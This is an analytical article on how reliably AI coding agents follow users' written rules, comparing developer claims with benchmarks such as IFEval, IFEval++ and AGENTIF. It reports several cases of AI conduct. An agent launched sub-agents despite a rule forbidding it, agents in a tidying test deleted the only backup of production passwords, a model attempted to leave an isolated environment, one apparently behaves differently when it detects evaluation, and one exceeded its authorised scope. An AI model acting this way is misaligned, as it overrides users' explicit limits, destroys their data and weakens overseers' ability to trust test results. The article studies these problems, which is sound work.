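# Do AI Models Follow Instructions as Reliably as Their Developers Say? Published Claims Against Practitioners' Experience

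## The disagreement and how violations are counted

Instruction following is the degree to which a language model does what people tell it to do and leaves alone what they tell it to leave alone. The instructions may come from a user or from the operator of a product that runs on the model. AI developers present their models as good at this, but many people who work with the models every day disagree, especially programmers. Programmers increasingly work through coding agents, which are language models that read and edit files and run commands to do programming tasks. Programmers also write down their standing instructions, which makes violations easy to point out.

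Issue 27032 on the public bug tracker for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is one such complaint. In *Model ignores CLAUDE.md instructions despite reading them at session start*, a user called chrispicht describes a session in which Claude Code first read and acknowledged the user's rules. One rule was never to launch several agents in parallel without permission. The rules required it to state its plan and the estimated cost, then wait for approval. When it entered plan mode, in which it works out a plan before changing anything, it launched three sub-agents in a single message without asking. The user rejected two of them, but all three had already started, and together they used about 27,000 tokens (the fragments of text by which providers measure and bill model use).

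Benchmark scores suggest that violations are rare. IFEval, a standard test of instruction following, consists of 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit or a forbidden keyword. LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark results, listed 64 models on it in June 2026, and the best open-source model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, scored 0.950. But Tech Trenches' *Your CLAUDE.md Is a Wish List, Not a Contract* repeats one developer's estimate that the rules people write for Cursor, another coding agent, work about 20 to 25% of the time. That estimate is second-hand and based on an impression. Neither figure means much unless the reader knows what it is a share of and what counted as a failure.

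### How a rule reaches the model

Programmers put their rules for a coding agent in an instruction file, a text file that the agent receives when it starts work. Claude Code's is called CLAUDE.md, and many other agents use AGENTS.md. Almost every open-source repository with such files has rules in them, and in 79.3% of the repositories some rules govern the agent's own behaviour, according to *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026).

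The harness, the software that supplies the model's prompts, tools, memory and permission checks, passes the instruction file to the model. When a session begins, Claude Code's harness collects the CLAUDE.md files from the directory where the user started it and from every directory above, joins them end to end, and sends the result as a user message after the system prompt, the standing text that opens every conversation. The rule is then in the model's context, the text from which the model computes what to write next. The context also contains the tool descriptions, the user's request, any code the agent has opened and everything the model has produced so far. The rule makes some outputs more likely and others less likely, but nothing at this stage checks the output against it. An instruction file has no built-in confirmation that the agent followed it, as McMillan (2026) points out in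 *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, so without extra tooling a missed instruction may go unnoticed.

In its documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic describes the files as "context, not enforced configuration" and does not promise strict compliance. For anything that must happen every time, it recommends a hook, which is a command that the harness runs at a fixed point, such as before each use of a tool, regardless of what the model decides. Permission settings can also block an action outright. chrispicht's rule could presumably have been written as a hook that blocks every sub-agent until the user agrees. But a hook cannot enforce a rule such as "prefer the simpler design", because no short program can tell when an agent has broken it.

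Cursor works in a similar way. In *Subagents don't maximize parallel dispatch*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user complained that the agent ran too few sub-agents at once, the opposite of chrispicht's complaint. The reply was that the model decides how many to launch, and that the most reliable workaround was to write the number into the instructions. Both users were trying to control this decision with a written instruction.

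### Four different complaints

The complaint "It ignored my rules" can describe four different events, with different causes and remedies. Only one of them is a plain failure to follow an instruction.

Sometimes the rule never reached the model. Claude Code could not read AGENTS.md directly until September 2026, so before then the model received no rules from a project that relied on that file alone without importing it. By default, Claude Code still reads AGENTS.md only if there is no CLAUDE.md in the working directory or above it, and a programmer who adds a private CLAUDE.local.md unintentionally turns off the shared AGENTS.md. An instruction file in a subdirectory loads only once the agent opens something there. If that file is longer than 40,000 characters, a model with a context window of 200,000 tokens receives only the beginning and a note about where to find the rest. When the harness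 condenses a long session, it rereads the project's main instruction file from disk, but instructions that the user gave only in conversation can be lost.

The harness can also cause failures that no user could diagnose. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) highlighted a bug in Claude Code that made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive. A step meant to run once, when a user resumed an idle session, ran again on every later turn. A user who saw Claude stop following a rule during those weeks would naturally have blamed the model.

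In other cases the model received the rule, but the rule was vague or contradicted another. Anthropic recommends "Use 2-space indentation" over "Format code properly", since two people could disagree about whether an agent had obeyed the second. It also warns that Claude may choose arbitrarily between contradictory instructions, and that a user's rules can compete with guidance that Claude Code adds on its own, for example about commits. *OctoBench* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 32 coding tasks, each with exactly one contradiction, and recorded which instruction they followed. When the project's documentation contradicted the user's request, every model followed the request more often, in 67 to 96% of cases. When the documentation contradicted the system prompt, the models followed the system prompt in 61 to 94% of cases. The set of tasks is small and the models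 date from late 2025, but if models treat instruction files like other project documentation, they will usually follow a request over a rule that contradicts it. The person who wrote the rule, often the same user some weeks earlier, will then see a violation even though the model did what the user asked.

Agents also sometimes break rules that were present and clear. Researchers can rule out misunderstanding by choosing an instruction nobody could misread. McMillan told Claude Code to begin every new or modified function with a particular comment, which a program can detect and which the agent never wrote unprompted. Even a clear rule may be followed less often when it doesn't stand out. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) tested three models on IFEval's instructions combined with a second task. When the prompt made the instruction stand out, compliance stayed between 90 and 100% however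 hard the second task was. When the instruction sat among the rest of the text in the ordinary way, compliance fell as the task got harder. These were short single prompts rather than coding sessions, but a rule in an instruction file usually doesn't stand out either, because it is one line among many while the agent works on something else.

Finally, the agent may have done more than anybody asked without breaking any written rule. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines such an act as one that the prompt does not authorise, expressly or by implication, and that changes something or reads something sensitive. Its main example is a casual request to tidy a directory of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and one is an old backup that holds the only copy of the production passwords. A cautious agent would delete the rubbish and ask about the rest,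 but three of the four agent products destroyed the backup.

Claude Code overstepped in 0.0% of the paired scenarios when the prompt stated the permitted scope, and in 17.1% when that statement was removed and the prompt was otherwise identical. Qu and colleagues treat this as a problem for test design, because a model that is told the boundary no longer has to infer it. The result also means that a complaint about overreach may concern an instruction the user never gave. Overreach also varied with the product around the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% to 27.7% of runs depending on the product, with the lowest rates in the one that stops to ask.

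Deciding what counts as a violation takes judgment. The scoring guide in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) sorts each action into requested work, collateral work that the request made necessary, and expansion of scope. It allows more latitude after a vague request ("fix the build") than after a precise one, and it treats an expansion as worse if the agent doesn't report it. An agent that carries out a foolish request, such as deleting the tests, has done nothing wrong by this standard.

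On chrispicht's account, the agent in issue 27032 had read a clear rule and then broke it. But the launch came on entry to plan mode, and if Claude Code's own directions for that mode encouraged parallel agents, the case should be counted as a conflict between instructions. The user could hardly have known about such a conflict. Whether a rule was in the context matters when counting violations, because a missing rule is a fault of the configuration or the harness, and counting it as a model failure overstates how often the model disregards instructions it has. For the user, all four cases are still failures of the product.

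### Violations per rule, per session and per user

Suppose everyone agrees on what a violation is. The rate still depends on the unit. Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, use two measures that are common in this field. Instruction-level accuracy is the share of individual instructions that the model followed. Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts in which it followed every one. A single set of outputs yields both figures, and they can be far apart. In OctoBench, whose main set has 217 coding tasks with an average of 32.7 separate checks each, the eight models passed between 80 and 86% of the checks. They completed only 10 to 28% of the tasks without failing any. (Some of the authors work at MiniMax, which makes two of the models.)

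For coding agents, the corresponding quantities are the per-rule rate, which is the share of applicable rules that the agent keeps, and the per-session rate, which is the share of sessions with at least one violation. A rule is applicable when the task gives the agent an occasion to keep or break it. If the agent keeps each applicable rule with probability p, independently of the others, then a session with n applicable rules has no violations with probability pⁿ. With p at 99% and 20 applicable rules per session, that is 0.99²⁰, or 82%. Over ten such sessions, the probability of no violations falls to 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%, so 87% of users would encounter at least one.

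| Applicable rules kept | Sessions with no violation (20 rules apply) | Users with no violation in ten sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | under 0.01% |
| 99% | 82% | 13% |
| 99.5% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 82% |

For nine in ten users to see no violations across ten sessions, the agent would have to follow applicable rules about 99.95% of the time, which allows one violation in roughly 1,900 occasions. Violations have little chance to accumulate in IFEval because each prompt contains at most three instructions.

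The table assumes that every rule is equally likely to be kept and that breaches are independent of one another, both within a session and between sessions. Real agents depart from these assumptions in several ways. In OctoBench, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, passed 85.6% of checks. If each task had 32.7 independent checks, about 0.6% of tasks would be free of violations, but the actual figure was 28%. Not every check applied in every run, but the two figures would agree only if about eight did. Violations evidently cluster in some tasks and leave others clean, which makes clean sessions more common than the table predicts.

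Interference between rules has the opposite effect. Harada and colleagues multiplied the success rates that models achieved on each instruction alone, and for prompts with ten instructions the prediction missed the true prompt-level accuracy by 34 percentage points on average. When they used the rates achieved with all ten instructions present, the error shrank to 2 points, because those rates already reflected the interference. In the most extreme case, Claude 3.5 Sonnet respected a limit on line length in code 97% of the time when it was the only style rule and 2% of the time alongside five others. That model dates from 2024, so the figure doesn't show how current models perform, but a per-rule rate from a test with one rule still should not be used in a calculation about twenty.

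The value of p also changes during a session. McMillan found that the odds of compliance fell by about 5.6% with each additional function the agent wrote, though the decline was not steady. Compliance also differed by 26 percentage points between two tasks with the same rule.

*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) found that adherence in real projects splits sharply between rules that agents follow consistently and rules they never follow. Of the departures from independence, this one matters most for the argument between developers and users. In the extreme case, agents would always follow 99% of rules and never follow the other 1%. If each user had 20 random rules that applied in every session, the per-rule rate would still be 99%, and 82% of sessions would still have no violations. But the same 82% of users would never see a violation, while the other 18%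 would see at least one in every session, and most of their colleagues could not reproduce the problem. If violations were independent, nearly every user would see one occasionally. The averages are the same in both cases, so a developer who publishes only the average doesn't show which one its users experience.

Compliance with prohibitions is also hard to measure because it is unclear what counts as an opportunity to comply. Claude Code could have launched parallel agents at almost any step of chrispicht's session, so its compliance rate for that rule looks excellent if every step where it refrained counts. If only the moments when it was about to launch agents count, there may have been just one, and it broke the rule then. It is also unclear whether launching three agents in one message counts as one violation or three.

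A count also gives every violation the same weight. The three sub-agents used up some of their user's tokens, while the backup deleted in the tidying test was the only copy of the production passwords. An agent that forgets a comment once a day may be less of a worry than one that destroys data once a year, but a single percentage won't show that.

So "do models follow instructions reliably?" can't be answered as worded. An answerable question would be how often an agent running a particular model in a particular harness breaks clear rules that had reached it, out of the occasions on which those rules applied. The answer would need to give that rate for each type of rule, along with how the violations are spread across sessions and users and how much damage they did.

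## What AI developers claim and what they concede

Anthropic and OpenAI, which make the widely used coding agents Claude Code and Codex, each released several new models between September and November 2026. Their launch announcements contain many statements that could be read as claims about following instructions, though few use that phrase. The companies write instead about intent, judgment, boundaries and "alignment", which roughly means that a model acts as its developer and users want.

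Nearly all of Anthropic's and OpenAI's claims about how well their models follow instructions are comparisons with earlier models. A developer could also report a model's score on a named test, or state its reliability in absolute terms, for instance that it follows 99% of the rules it receives.

### Better than the last model

According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the model is much less likely than other recent models to "act outside the boundaries it's been given". Anthropic also reports its best scores so far on an automated behavioural audit, which puts a model through simulated situations and scores its behaviour. Franzen (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* that the audit has roughly 2,000 scenarios and that Opus 5.5 did better than recent Claude models on nearly every measure. Two outside organisations,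 METR and Frontier Design, also tested the model before release, but the audit and its scores are Anthropic's own.

Other claims about Opus 5.5 take the same form. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the model follows writing instructions more closely. InfoCity's Russian-language *Anthropic выпустила Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) gives one of the few figures, reporting that in tests Opus 5.5 tried to leave an isolated environment about 85% less often than Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. According to Goel's *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities*, Anthropic claimed that Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, matched or outperformed recent versions on most alignment measures, so it may have done worse on some.

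A new model can improve at following instructions and get worse at a skill that following instructions depends on. AllThings.How's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's April 2026 safety and capability report, lists better instruction following than Opus 4.6 but a decline in retrieving several separate items from a long text. An agent deep in a long session has to retrieve its rules in a similar way.

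OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra on its developer forum, *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, credits the model with "substantial improvements in understanding user intent" but gives no number or test. A later post for business customers, *GPT‑6 Astra*, reports results from OpenAI's internal benchmark for safety in computer use, which includes scenarios where a model might expose confidential information, share a dashboard too broadly or delete data. On this benchmark, Astra's rate of unintended outcomes was 89% below GPT-5.6 Sol's and 74.7% below that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

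Those percentages give the ratios between the models' rates of unintended outcomes, but not the rates themselves. If GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended outcome in a share *s* of the scenarios, Astra did so in 0.11*s*, and Fable 5.1 in 0.11*s* ÷ 0.253, or about 0.43*s*. OpenAI doesn't give *s*, and its claim would be true in every row of this table.

| If GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was | Claude Fable 5.1's was | and GPT-6 Astra's was |
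|---|---|---|
| 80% | 35% | 8.8% |
| 20% | 8.7% | 2.2% |
| 2% | 0.9% | 0.2% |

Sol can't have failed in more than 100% of scenarios, so Astra failed in at most 11%. It must have failed in some, since OpenAI adds that extra confirmation steps and automated review improved Astra's results further.

Even the ratios may be misleading. OpenAI chose what it calls the hardest business scenarios, so the rates in ordinary work are probably lower, and nobody outside OpenAI can say whether Astra's advantage is as large there. OpenAI also ran the benchmark during training. If the results influenced that training, Astra had a benefit that Fable 5.1 could not have had. The harness matters too, because Qu and colleagues saw the same model overstep far more often in some products than in others. The benchmark is internal, so outsiders can't rerun the comparison to check any of this.

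Even if the improvement is real and large, users can go on seeing violations. Suppose an older model kept 95% of applicable rules and its successor broke 89% fewer. The successor would keep 99.45%. With 20 applicable rules per session and independent breaches, the share of sessions with no violation would rise from 36% to 90%, which any developer would be right to advertise. One session in ten would still contain a violation, and over ten sessions about two users in three would encounter one. (The 89% serves only as an illustration, since OpenAI measured something other than project rules.)

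OpenAI's newest claims concern instructions closer to those users write. The company says GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, follows users' templates more closely when it produces slides, spreadsheets and documents, as reported in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). A Romanian report, Playtech's *OpenAI lansează GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol*, specifies the template's colours, graphic elements and font sizes. A program could check each of these, so this is one claim an outsider with a set of templates and access to both models could test.

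Many programmers use a cheaper model than the flagship, and OpenAI extends its claims to those models too. *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* says that OpenAI trained the two smaller models with methods similar to Astra's, and that this brought Astra's advances in alignment to them. OpenAI's list of releases later described GPT-6.1 Sol as having "near-Astra intelligence" at a fifth of Astra's standard token prices. Near-Astra intelligence doesn't imply that Sol follows instructions nearly as reliably as Astra, so Astra's figures can't replace a measurement of Sol.

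### Scores on named tests

The launch announcements do contain absolute scores on named tests, some run by outside organisations. But most of these tests measure whether the model finished the work. Zapier's AutomationBench, which Anthropic cites for Opus 5, measures whether a model completes business tasks from start to finish, and Agents' Last Exam, which OpenAI cites for GPT-6.2 Astra, covers multi-step professional work. An agent can complete such a task and still break a standing instruction along the way.

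Two of Anthropic's own small tests are more informative here because they include the number of attempts. In one, Anthropic asked Opus 5.5 to cut load times across every page of a web app. The model succeeded in 39 of 40 attempts, while Opus 5 made smaller improvements that also changed how the app behaved. In the other, described by InfoCity, Opus 5.5 used archived web pages to write reports on a company's financial results, and a report failed if it contained a single invented figure or quotation. Sixteen of the 18 reports passed. Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 failed a similar test altogether.

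The second result is close to a per-session failure rate for one strict constraint, although it is unclear from the account whether the prompt stated that constraint. Two failures in 18 is 11%, but with so few attempts the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 35%. Anthropic presented this as a success, and it was one compared with the earlier models, but a user who had told the model never to invent a number would still want to check every report.

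### Where the expectation of reliability comes from

None of these statements gives an absolute rate at which a model follows its instructions. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5* (July 2026), Anthropic makes no claim in its own voice about following users' instructions. Its closest claim is that Opus 5 adheres better than three earlier models to Claude's Constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave. That claim concerns the developer's rules, which don't include a user's rule about commits or parallel agents.

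The language about reliability in the same post comes from customers. Lovable, whose product builds apps from descriptions, praises "reliable results, build after build". Another customer says the model maintained its objection when he insisted on a design, and that this kind of judgment lets his team trust it with less oversight. Anthropic chose which testimonials to print, so they show the impression it wanted to give and reveal little about the typical customer.

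OpenAI's wording encourages a similar inference. It calls GPT-6 Astra the most intelligent and aligned model in the world, and 9to5Google's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, ‘the world’s most intelligent and aligned model’* quotes it as saying that users can delegate tasks "with greater confidence in Astra's judgment". Both claims are comparisons, so they could be true of a model that often breaks rules if other models break them more often. But few people read advertising that strictly. Someone who sees the superlative next to a benchmark score of 95% will probably conclude that the model almost always keeps a clear rule, and will treat the first broken rule as proof that the developer lied. The dispute is therefore partly about a claim that readers inferred. The developers are still partly responsible for that inference, since they benefit from it and neither the Opus 5 post nor OpenAI's business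 post includes an estimate of how often the model will break a rule.

The same announcements also advertise initiative, which can conflict with literal obedience. Anthropic's examples of Opus 5's "agency and thoroughness" include a task in which the model had to rebuild a machine part from a drawing it was deliberately given no way to view. The model wrote its own computer vision program to extract the geometry from the raw pixels. The result was impressive and nobody had forbidden the method, but an agent with the same disposition might well do the same in a project that requires approval for new tools, where it would be a violation. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* quotes Anthropic as advertising Fable 5.2's "strong engineering judgment" and good results "from even ambiguous requests". To get good results from an ambiguous request, a model has to decide for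 itself what the user left unsaid, and it will sometimes choose something the user doesn't want.

Developers also don't want a model that does everything it is told. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that, in tests of security tasks without the extra safeguards used in production, the model helped with legitimate and dual-use work more often than any other model tested, and refused malicious requests least often. Both results could fairly be described as following instructions better, but only the first is welcome.

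### What the documentation concedes

Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code is far more guarded than its launch posts. Anthropic declines to promise strict compliance with CLAUDE.md and lists "Claude isn't following my CLAUDE.md" among the most common issues with its memory features. The support page doesn't distinguish cases where the model broke a rule from cases where the file never loaded, and most of the suggested fixes address loading problems and vague or conflicting instructions.

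Anthropic advises keeping each CLAUDE.md file under 200 lines because longer files "reduce adherence", but it gives no figure for the size of the effect. Claude Code warns users at startup when a file exceeds the recommended length, or when several files of acceptable length are too long in total. Splitting a long file into imported pieces doesn't shorten what the model receives, since the pieces load together. Anthropic suggests moving rules that matter for only part of a project into files that load when Claude works on matching code. It also advises users to add to CLAUDE.md whenever Claude repeats a mistake. A user who does this for a year may end up with a file so long that Claude follows the existing rules less reliably.

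When rules conflict, Claude Code won't necessarily follow the more specific one. It loads a user's personal rules before the project's rules, but neither set overrides the other. Users can run `/doctor prompt-audit` to have Claude look for contradictions and outdated instructions and propose edits.

Anthropic tells organisations to use CLAUDE.md for guidance and to put rules that must hold into managed settings, which the software enforces whatever Claude decides. The division is sensible but easy to miss. One Anthropic document gives "Run `npm test` before committing" as an example of a well-written CLAUDE.md instruction, and further down recommends a hook for anything that must run before every commit. These don't contradict each other, because the first is advice about wording and the second is about enforcement. But a programmer who copied the example without reading further would have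 good reason to be annoyed if the agent committed untested code.

Both companies are also adding checks outside the model. Anthropic has introduced a classifier, a second model that screens a coding agent's actions before they run, and OpenAI offers policies that require a person's approval before consequential actions. These checks would be of little use if the models kept to their instructions on their own.

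These concessions are less informative than they seem, because a disclaimer is easy to write and protects the company that writes it. "No guarantee of strict compliance" would be true whether a model broke one rule in ten thousand or one in five.

Anthropic's admissions about its own testing are more useful. Digital Trends' *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5.5 with Fable 5.1 level performance* reports that Opus 5.5 often seems to detect when it is being evaluated, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. If the model is more careful when it recognises a test, the audit overstates how well it respects boundaries in real use. The size of that error is unknown, and a larger audit of the same kind wouldn't reveal it.

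### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Giving up a flagship release is expensive, which makes this decision better evidence than an advertisement or a disclaimer. OpenAI evidently tests for overreach and holds its models to some standard, and it built a model that failed that standard only weeks after launching one that it called its most aligned yet.

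GPT-6.1 Astra may have been worse than GPT-6 Astra, or OpenAI may have tested it harder or raised the standard. Without the failure rate and the threshold, nobody outside the company can tell which explanation is right or how close the released models come to the same threshold. GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, less than two months after the decision.

The episode also changes how to read repeated claims that a new model is better than the last. OpenAI doesn't publish a launch post for a model that does badly enough on its tests, so the public record would look like steady improvement even if some models in development were worse than the ones before them.

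### What only the developers can count

The figures above come from constructed tests. Users want to know how often violations happen in real use, but neither the Opus 5 post nor OpenAI's business post on Astra gives that rate. Meta's study of its own internal coding assistant belongs with the other evidence from recorded sessions.

A developer is much better placed than an outsider to do this count. The company that runs the service can potentially see which model answered, what the harness sent it and what the user wrote next. Users often can't even see which model answered. By default, when Anthropic's safety classifiers flag a request to Opus 5 in Claude Code, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead, so some complaints about Opus 5 may be about Opus 4.8.

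Even developers have limited access to records of how their models are used. OpenAI offers Zero Data Retention to eligible business customers, and it presumably can't search those customers' sessions for violations afterwards. Claude Code's notes on users' corrections could help identify broken rules, but they stay on the user's machine, and Claude selects which corrections to save.

The developers also have an obvious interest in which numbers they publish, and even a low violation rate from production traffic would be awkward for them. If 20 rules applied in each of a million sessions and the model followed 99.9% of them, there would still be about 20,000 violations, and a competitor could quote that number without mentioning that it was out of 20 million. For now, the developers' comparisons are reasonable evidence about the direction of change on the tests they chose, but weak evidence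 about how often a model will break a programmer's rules in everyday use.

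## Instruction-following benchmarks and what their scores mean

A public benchmark of instruction following is a fixed set of prompts with a published method for checking whether a model's answers meet their requirements. Outsiders can rerun it, and it gives an absolute rate, which developers' launch posts rarely do for instruction following. But the rates vary widely, even for a single model. *AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 87.0% on IFEval. On the AGENTIF benchmark itself, which was built from the prompts of real agent products, the model scored 58.5% on one measure and 26.4% on another. All three figures can be correct because they are shares of different things.

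### How IFEval scores an answer

In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) limited IFEval to 25 kinds of constraint that a short program can check, because nobody can say exactly when an answer has satisfied an instruction like "write with a funny tone". The constraints include word limits, forbidden words, an exact number of bullet points and output in JSON, a structured format that other programs can read. The researchers, most of them at Google, added one to three constraints to ordinary requests. They used a language model to remove illogical combinations and reword the rest, then checked every prompt by hand.

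Surge AI (2025), a company that sells human-written test and training data, gives an example of such a prompt, which asks for a research proposal on how language evolves, with no commas, no letter "c" and at least 250 words. Suppose a model writes "Sure, here it is:" followed by a 248-word proposal with no commas and no "c". Strict scoring applies each check to the whole answer. The opening line brings the answer to 252 words but contains a comma, so the answer meets two of the three constraints and fails the prompt.

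Under strict scoring, an answer can fail because of a trivial departure. If a prompt requires an email to end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold, the formatting marks prevent an exact match. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a loose score, for which the program checks eight versions of the answer: the original and copies with the formatting marks, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these removed. A constraint counts as met if any version meets it.

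| Constraint | Whole answer (252 words) | Without the first line (248 words) | Strict result | Loose result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No commas | broken | met | fail | pass |
| No letter "c" | met | met | pass | pass |
| At least 250 words | met | broken | pass | pass |

The proposal passes under loose scoring, although no single version of it meets all three constraints. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that loose scoring can pass some answers that break a length limit, and they offer it only as a complement to strict scoring.

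IFEval has a strict and a loose way of scoring, and each gives a rate per constraint and a rate per prompt, so a single run produces four scores. For GPT-4 in November 2023, they ranged from 76.9% (whole prompts, strict) to 85.4% (constraints, loose). Two IFEval scores are therefore hard to compare unless both are reported with their scoring method.

None of the checks tests the content of the answer. As Surge AI points out, a proposal full of nonsense about migrating birds would get full marks if it avoided commas and the letter "c". Surge AI has an interest in this criticism because it sells the alternative, but the criticism is correct.

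### Why high scores stopped separating models

In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-5 at 95.9% on IFEval, or 22 failures in 541 prompts. A score near 95% could easily shift by two points in either direction on another 541 prompts of the same kind, so ranking a model at 96% above one at 94% means little.

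A few of the original prompts are also faulty. Dong and colleagues found one that required the letter "o" at least six times while the program checked for fewer than six, so a model could pass only by disobeying the prompt. Another required the model to repeat a sentence that contained commas without using any commas. The researchers corrected the faulty prompts before testing GPT-5 and the other models. A score measured on the uncorrected set may include failures caused by faulty prompts, and when models score near the maximum, a few failures can change their ranking.

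Developers have also known IFEval's 25 kinds of constraint since 2023 and can train on similar prompts. Researchers still use the test. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following*, a training paper from August 2026, reports IFEval scores alongside scores on IFBench, a newer and harder benchmark with 58 kinds of constraint. None of the 58 appear in IFEval, so IFBench can help show whether a model has learned to follow constraints in general or only the familiar ones.

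### The same request in ten wordings

People expect a model that follows an instruction once to follow it again when the wording changes slightly. Dong and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and the Chinese technology company Ant Group, tested this expectation in a pilot with Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba. They gave it 48 prompts that had a word limit and varied the limit from 50 to 800 in steps of ten. A change as slight as "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make the model fail many prompts it had passed.

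The full benchmark, IFEval++, adds nine "cousins", written by a language model, to each of IFEval's 541 prompts. Three cousins reword the request without changing its meaning. Three add a compatible constraint that doesn't count towards the score, such as a single blank line between paragraphs. The last three change the original constraint, so that "at least 400 words" might become "around 450 words", and the checking program is updated to match. If the constraint can't be adjusted, as with JSON output, they change the task instead.

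A model gets credit for a group of prompts only if it passes every one. For *k* prompts with answers y₁ to yₖ,

reliable@k = 1 if passed(y₁) + passed(y₂) + … + passed(yₖ) = k, and 0 otherwise,

where passed(y) is 1 if the answer meets all the constraints that count, under strict scoring, and 0 if it doesn't. The model's score is the average over all 541 groups. With *k* = 1 only the original prompt counts, and the score is ordinary IFEval accuracy. The headline results use *k* = 10.

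The researchers tested 46 models, 20 of them proprietary and 26 open-source. These five show the range:

| Model | Original prompt passed | All ten prompts passed | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 78.4% | 18.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 92.1% | 71.0% | 22.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 84.3% | 61.6% | 27.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6% | 27.9% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0% | 22.2% | 61.8% |

GPT-5's score fell the least, and Llama-3.3-70B's fell the least among the open-source models. The "up to 61.8%" in the paper's abstract is the relative drop for Qwen3-0.6B, a tiny model that few people would choose for serious work. Its score fell by 36 percentage points. Gemma-3-27B ranked 17th among the open-source models on IFEval but 7th on IFEval++, so accuracy on single prompts is an imperfect guide to consistency.

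A model's score inevitably falls when it has to pass ten prompts instead of one. If GPT-5's failures had been independent, it would have passed all ten in 66% of groups. It passed all ten in more groups than that, so its failures cluster in certain groups.

A fairer baseline is to give the model the identical prompt ten times, with some randomness in its output. Llama-3.3-70B passed all ten repetitions for 85.6% of prompts, so most of its fall to 71.0% came with the changes to the prompts. Qwen3-8B went from 87.6% on a single attempt to 71.0% over ten repetitions and 58.8% over the ten cousins. More than half of its fall would have happened if nobody had changed a word. (The comparison is rough, because the runs on the cousins used no randomness.)

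Rewording a prompt reduced GPT-5's reliability the least. GPT-5 passed the original prompt and all three rewordings in 90.4% of groups. The figure was 88.7% when the three variants changed the constraint or task, and 86.5% when they added a constraint.

The kind of constraint mattered far more. Dong and colleagues compared how often six leading models met a constraint in individual prompts with how often they met it in all ten prompts of a group. The average gap was 3.1 percentage points when the constraint was to include a title and 41.0 points when it was to write entirely in capitals. GPT-5 met the JSON constraint in 88.8% of individual prompts, but in all ten prompts for only 52.9% of groups. The percentages imply that only 17 groups had this constraint, so the group figure is imprecise, but it would still matter to a programmer whose software rejects malformed JSON.

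A single cousin prompt that is impossible to satisfy would make a model fail the whole group, so the results depend heavily on the quality of the cousins. The researchers screened them with GPT-5-mini, giving it each cousin and the code of the checking program, and tuned it to flag too many prompts rather than too few. In tests on prompts with planted errors, it caught 898 of 900 during development and 2,997 of 3,000 afterwards.

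Planted errors may be easier to catch than accidental ones, though, and even a low fault rate can affect many groups. If 1% of cousins were impossible to pass, about 9% of groups would contain at least one. GPT-5 passed 78.4% of groups, so impossible prompts can hardly affect more than about a fifth of them. They might explain part of GPT-5's fall, but they can't explain why Qwen3-0.6B fell so much further. Differences in difficulty also contribute, since "around 450 words" is harder to satisfy than "at least 400", and a model that fails only the harder version isn't meaningfully inconsistent.

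Dong and colleagues also tried adding a system prompt that encouraged the model to follow instructions, but it didn't help. Training a small model on more cousins of IFEval's prompts did help, raising its score on all ten prompts from 34.8% to above 45%. Developers could do the same, so IFEval++ may become less informative, as IFEval has, once they start to care about it.

### What "under 30% of instructions" refers to

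The often-repeated finding that AI agents follow fewer than 30% of instructions comes from AGENTIF. Qi and colleagues collected the system prompts of 50 agent applications, including Cursor, and combined each with user requests to make 707 prompts. The prompts average 1,723 words and 11.9 constraints, compared with about 40 words and 1.5 constraints in IFEval.

They used the same answers to calculate a rate per constraint, which they call the constraint success rate, and a rate per prompt, which they call the instruction success rate. Both rates exclude constraints that didn't apply. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest constraint success rate, 59.8%, and an instruction success rate of 26.9%. Alibaba's QwQ-32B had the highest instruction success rate, 27.2%.

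The figure of "fewer than 30%" is the share of whole prompts that the best model followed perfectly. In AGENTIF, an "instruction" is the entire prompt, with a dozen constraints on average, whereas in IFEval it is a single constraint. The best of these models followed about six in ten constraints, but a reader who uses IFEval's definition will conclude that agents break at least seven in ten. Six in ten is still a poor result, though the models date from 2024 and early 2025.

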